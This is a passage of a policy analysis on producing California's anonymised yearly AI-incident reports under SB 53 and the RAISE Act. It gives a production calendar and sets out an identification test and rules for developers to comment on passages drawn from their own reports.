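SB 53 and the RAISE Act require incident information in the yearly reports to be anonymous, so for now the agencies can't name the companies involved. They can still name companies when reporting on compliance, for example by listing who signed a statement of completeness and who sent their internal-use summaries on time. Legislators should revisit anonymity after two or three reports. If outsiders keep finding reportable incidents that companies concealed, anonymity is doing little to encourage candour, and the state would lose little by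 naming the companies.

### A production calendar

Two months is enough time to prepare a report on a handful of incidents. Cal OES has only about four weeks for its first one, so it will have to shorten every step:

| Step | Normal year: finish by | First report: finish by |
|---|---|---|
| Data cut-off | 31 October | 30 November 2026 |
| Merge duplicates, fill in missing dates, and compare the list with public sources and the Attorney General's records | 20 November | 7 December |
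| Write the draft, and have a second person recount every figure from the files | 30 November | 11 December |
| Test whether readers can identify a company, and check for security risks | 7 December | 15 December |
| Let developers comment on the parts drawn from their own reports | 14 December | 18 December |
| Get legal approval and settle the final text | 21 December | 23 December |
| Send the report to the Legislature and governor, and publish it | 31 December | 31 December |

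For the identification test, the agency gives the draft to someone who hasn't seen the files and asks them to spend a day trying to name the companies from public sources. If they name one, staff remove the detail that identified it and repeat the test.

Before publication, developers should see only the passages based on their own reports, because a full draft could give one developer early clues about another. They may object that a passage reveals a trade secret or an unfixed weakness, but not that it makes them look bad. The agency should record each objection and any changes made in response.

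An early cut-off leaves time for checking but makes the report less current. With a cut-off of 31 October, an incident that staff review on 1 November 2027 would not appear until 31 December 2028, 14 months later. A half-yearly update of the main counts would shorten that wait, but each update would cover fewer incidents and need its own identification test.
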